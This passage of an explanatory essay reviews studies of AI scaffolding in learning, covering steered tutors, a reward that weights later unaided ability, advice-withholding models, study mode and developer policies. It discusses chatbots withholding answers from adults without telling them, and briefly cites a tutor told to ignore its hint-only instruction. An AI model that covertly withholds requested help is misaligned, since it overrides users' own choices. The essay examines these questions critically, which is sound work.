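People sometimes learn more with an ordinary chatbot than with no AI, so a gain over no AI doesn't prove that scaffolding works. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. About half could use ordinary ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, which could be chance (p = 0.068).

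Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for up to 22% of the gap on the first test. More students in the AI group broke the rules during that test, but nobody broke them on the test a week later.

Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. The 9% who only used it to do the work for them produced better essays than the control group in the first session, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. This group was about six people, and they chose to use ChatGPT that way.

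The fixed study time may also have helped. Students had little reason to rush, and those with ChatGPT spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. With ordinary homework, they could have used ChatGPT to finish early.

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier experiments that compared students who had AI with students who didn't. On later tests without AI, the AI groups scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average. This average includes both ordinary chatbots and special tutors, as well as the Turkish loss.

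To measure what scaffolding adds, researchers have to compare people who use the same kind of AI with and without scaffolding. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned some learners to be steered towards doing more of the thinking themselves. The table shows scores on later tests taken without AI.

| Subject and method of steering | Ordinary AI compared with no AI | Steered AI compared with no AI | Steered AI compared with ordinary AI |
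|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, GPT Tutor | −0.19 SD | −0.01 SD | +0.18 SD |
| Programming, a tutor called Iris | −0.01 SD | −0.07 SD | No clear difference |
| Construction engineering, a set sequence of prompts | +0.09 SD | +0.86 SD | +0.78 SD |
| Esperanto, written advice | +0.04 SD | −0.12 SD | No gain |
| Econometrics, written guidance | – | – | +0.22 SD |
| Reading, a requirement to take notes | – | – | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |

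(A dash means that Contractor and Reyes give no such comparison. The differences don't always match exactly because of rounding.)

Steering raised scores in four of the six experiments. Four of the experiments had a group without AI, but only the engineering one found a clear gain over that group. It had just 95 students split among three groups, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

Delaying the help may not be enough. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment in Berlin, students read textbook extracts on economics. Those who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher on a later exam than those with only the textbook. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes first scored 0.13 SD higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had less time with the tutor, so a shorter delay or a longer session might have produced a different result.

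Advice to learners worked in an econometrics course at a Chilean university, which *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) studied under ordinary conditions. The Esperanto students who received advice pasted in fewer questions but didn't score higher. This might be because they had only a single session, while the econometrics students had weeks to apply the advice and an exam that mattered.

All of these trials tested learners. They show that scaffolding can prevent failure to learn, but not whether it prevents deskilling in someone like the office manager. An experienced manager may not need hints. Doing some leases without the chatbot would be a more direct way to stay in practice, but these trials can't show how many would be enough.

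### Choosing help by its effect on later ability

Software could choose a form of help by weighing how well it works now against what the user will be able to do later. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried this. Two of them had also worked on the cognitive forcing experiment with photos of meals. Their software tried to maximise

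r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly and 0 if not, and d is scored the same way for a later question on the same topic, which the user answers without AI. The weight λ runs from 0, where only the current answer counts, to 1, where only the later answer counts.

Suppose people who are shown the answer get 80% of current questions right but only 55% of later ones. In the same example, people who are shown an explanation without the answer would get 70% of current questions right and 65% of later ones.

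| Invented example | Average r if people see the answer | Average r if they see only an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| λ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

What the software should show depends on how much weight (λ) is given to the user's later ability. It should show the answer when λ is below 0.5 and only the explanation when λ is above 0.5.

In the experiments, people decided which of two exercise programmes suited a fictional person. The software could offer no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or a button that revealed the recommendation. From 142 people's answers, it learned which option had worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking and which had worked best for people who don't.

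With λ = 0, it mostly showed a recommendation with an explanation when the AI was right and gave no help when the AI was wrong, which was possible only because the researchers had labeled the wrong recommendations for it. With λ = 1, it more often gave people who don't enjoy effortful thinking an explanation alone or a button.

In two further experiments, the λ = 0 version improved people's immediate accuracy, but the λ = 1 version was much less effective at improving learning. In the first experiment, with 316 people, the λ = 1 version led to higher final test scores than the λ = 0 version only among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Even they learned no more than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the second, with 964 people, the two versions didn't differ significantly in how much people learned.

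Buçinca and colleagues think this happened partly because none of the available forms of help reliably improved learning. Learning is also harder to measure than accuracy. The software could measure accuracy after every question, but it had only a few later questions to judge whether earlier help had taught people anything.

Their first experiment also shows that protecting skill can conflict with preventing false belief. When the AI was wrong, an explanation alone led to more overreliance than the other forms of help. Yet for the people who learned more with the λ = 1 software, this was the form of help it used most. People may have thought harder about the explanation and reached the AI's wrong answer themselves by working out what it implied.

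### Knowing when to stay silent

In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) also let an AI withhold advice, but they do so because their simulated user ignores the AI after receiving too much unnecessary advice. Their model has no term for the user's later ability and keeps the user's skill fixed.

The simulated user always succeeds alone at familiar tasks and succeeds at 30% of unfamiliar ones. The AI is never wrong, so the user succeeds whenever they follow its advice. Each piece of unnecessary advice reduces the chance that they will follow the next one by 30%. After three such pieces, a user who started out following everything has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34 chance of following the AI's advice. On an unfamiliar task, their chance of success is then

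0.34 + 0.66 × 0.3 = 0.54

It would have been 1 if the AI had given no advice during the familiar tasks. In one simulated run of 100 tasks, the user got 91% right when the AI gave advice selectively, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. Steyvers and Mayer haven't yet tested the model's assumptions on people.

This policy could be bad for learners because it withholds help on tasks they have already mastered and gives them the answer on unfamiliar ones, where they have the most to learn. To protect skill, the model would have to account for how practice improves the user's chance of succeeding alone.

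Suppose the AI withholds its answers on ten unfamiliar tasks, and the user gets about three right instead of ten. If that practice raises their unaided success rate from 30% to 60%, they gain an average of 0.3 right answers on each later task they do without AI, so they would need to do 24 such tasks to make up for the seven they lost. If they will always have a reliable AI available, the practice never makes up for those lost answers. Later ability should therefore count for a lot when the user is a student with an exam coming up, and for little when the user will do the task only once.

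### Switching to a chatbot that just answers

People who tire of study mode's guiding questions can leave it or open another chatbot. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team accepts that people can use the standard version of ChatGPT as an "answer machine".

In a simple model by Contractor and Reyes, a student has AI write an essay if the result is good enough compared with what they would have written. The more the student values learning, the better the AI's essay has to be. The model implies that more students will hand over their work as chatbots improve. Students who care least about learning would gain the most from scaffolding, but they also have the most reason to avoid it.

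In the Sierra Leone trial, only 5% of the conversations focused on getting direct answers, but the students were in class with a teacher and shared a device with a partner. Students doing homework alone could ask for direct answers much more often.

Schools can make switching less attractive by giving more weight to supervised tests, since copied homework doesn't help with those. This may not be enough, because many of the Turkish students with GPT Base asked it for answers even though they faced a graded exam without it.

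People can switch away from learning modes, which weakens the case for them, especially where chatbot use is unsupervised. But the modes can still help some students who want to learn and give in to an easy answer only because it is already on the screen. For these students, being able to choose a learning mode in advance may be enough.

### Time and paternalism

Scaffolding takes time, and often the user doesn't want to learn. If a guided conversation added three minutes to each of 500 leases a year, the firm would spend an extra 25 hours on them. That might be worthwhile for a new employee who will need to read leases unaided, but not for someone reading the only lease they will ever sign, who needs a correct date and a way to check it.

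Withholding an answer from an adult who has asked for it can also be paternalistic. This objection is weak when people turn on a study mode themselves, or when a teacher chooses a hint-only tool for a class. It is stronger when an ordinary chatbot withholds answers to make users learn, without telling them. It would be stronger still if software chose the help from a personality score, as in the exercise experiments, without telling users.

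A paternalist could reply that people don't realise what they are losing, but the evidence on this is mixed. The Turkish students with GPT Base did worse without noticing. Contractor and Reyes asked their students to estimate how much ChatGPT had affected, or would have affected, their scores in the test a week later. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed a gain of 3.0 points on average, close to the measured 3.9. Those who had not been allowed to use it guessed 25.5. More than half of all the students also said that AI's effect on learning depends on how people use it.

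People don't necessarily dislike help that makes them think. In the first exercise experiment, participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking trusted the λ = 1 version more than constant recommendations. In this group, those who learned more also tended to enjoy the task more.

A chatbot often can't tell whether a user wants to learn. The same question about a discounted coat might come from a pupil doing homework or a parent checking that homework. The chatbot could ask once, at the start of a conversation, whether the user wants the answer or help finding it. That would take a few seconds and leave the decision to the user.

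### What developers say, and what their models do

Liu and colleagues, who ran the fraction experiments, call user-facing fixes "band-aids" and want developers to build models that support people's long-term competence. Study mode fits the "band-aid" description because it adds instructions to the same model and works only for people who turn it on. OpenAI seems to accept part of the criticism, since it says it plans to train study mode's behaviour directly into its main models.

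The description applies less well to remedies that change how people work. Giving students guidance and requiring people to take notes both raised later scores without any change to the model. Even if a model were trained to withhold help, people could switch to a competitor, and the model would still have to identify which users want to learn.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve may. This is close to choosing λ according to the user's goals. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behaviour, discourages emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a different problem from loss of skill. Its first version also included an example of a maths tutor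 whose developer had asked for hints only. The model was supposed to give only hints even if the student told it to ignore that instruction.

Stated aims don't show how models behave in practice. In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages contained a scaffolding question and 2% gave a direct solution, so a model can withhold solutions when its instructions and the lesson are designed for that. Teo and colleagues tested models without such a design, and those models intervened early and gave away most of the solution. The test didn't include Claude or measure whether a model responds differently to people who want to learn and people who don't.

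Training models to protect skill will also require better measurements, because users can rate a reply immediately but a loss of skill may not show for months. OpenAI is developing ways to track students' persistence, recall and motivation over time. It is studying these measures with the University of Tartu and Stanford among nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. If the measures predict what students can do without AI, developers could use them to estimate d, the later ability about which the software in the exercise experiments had little data.
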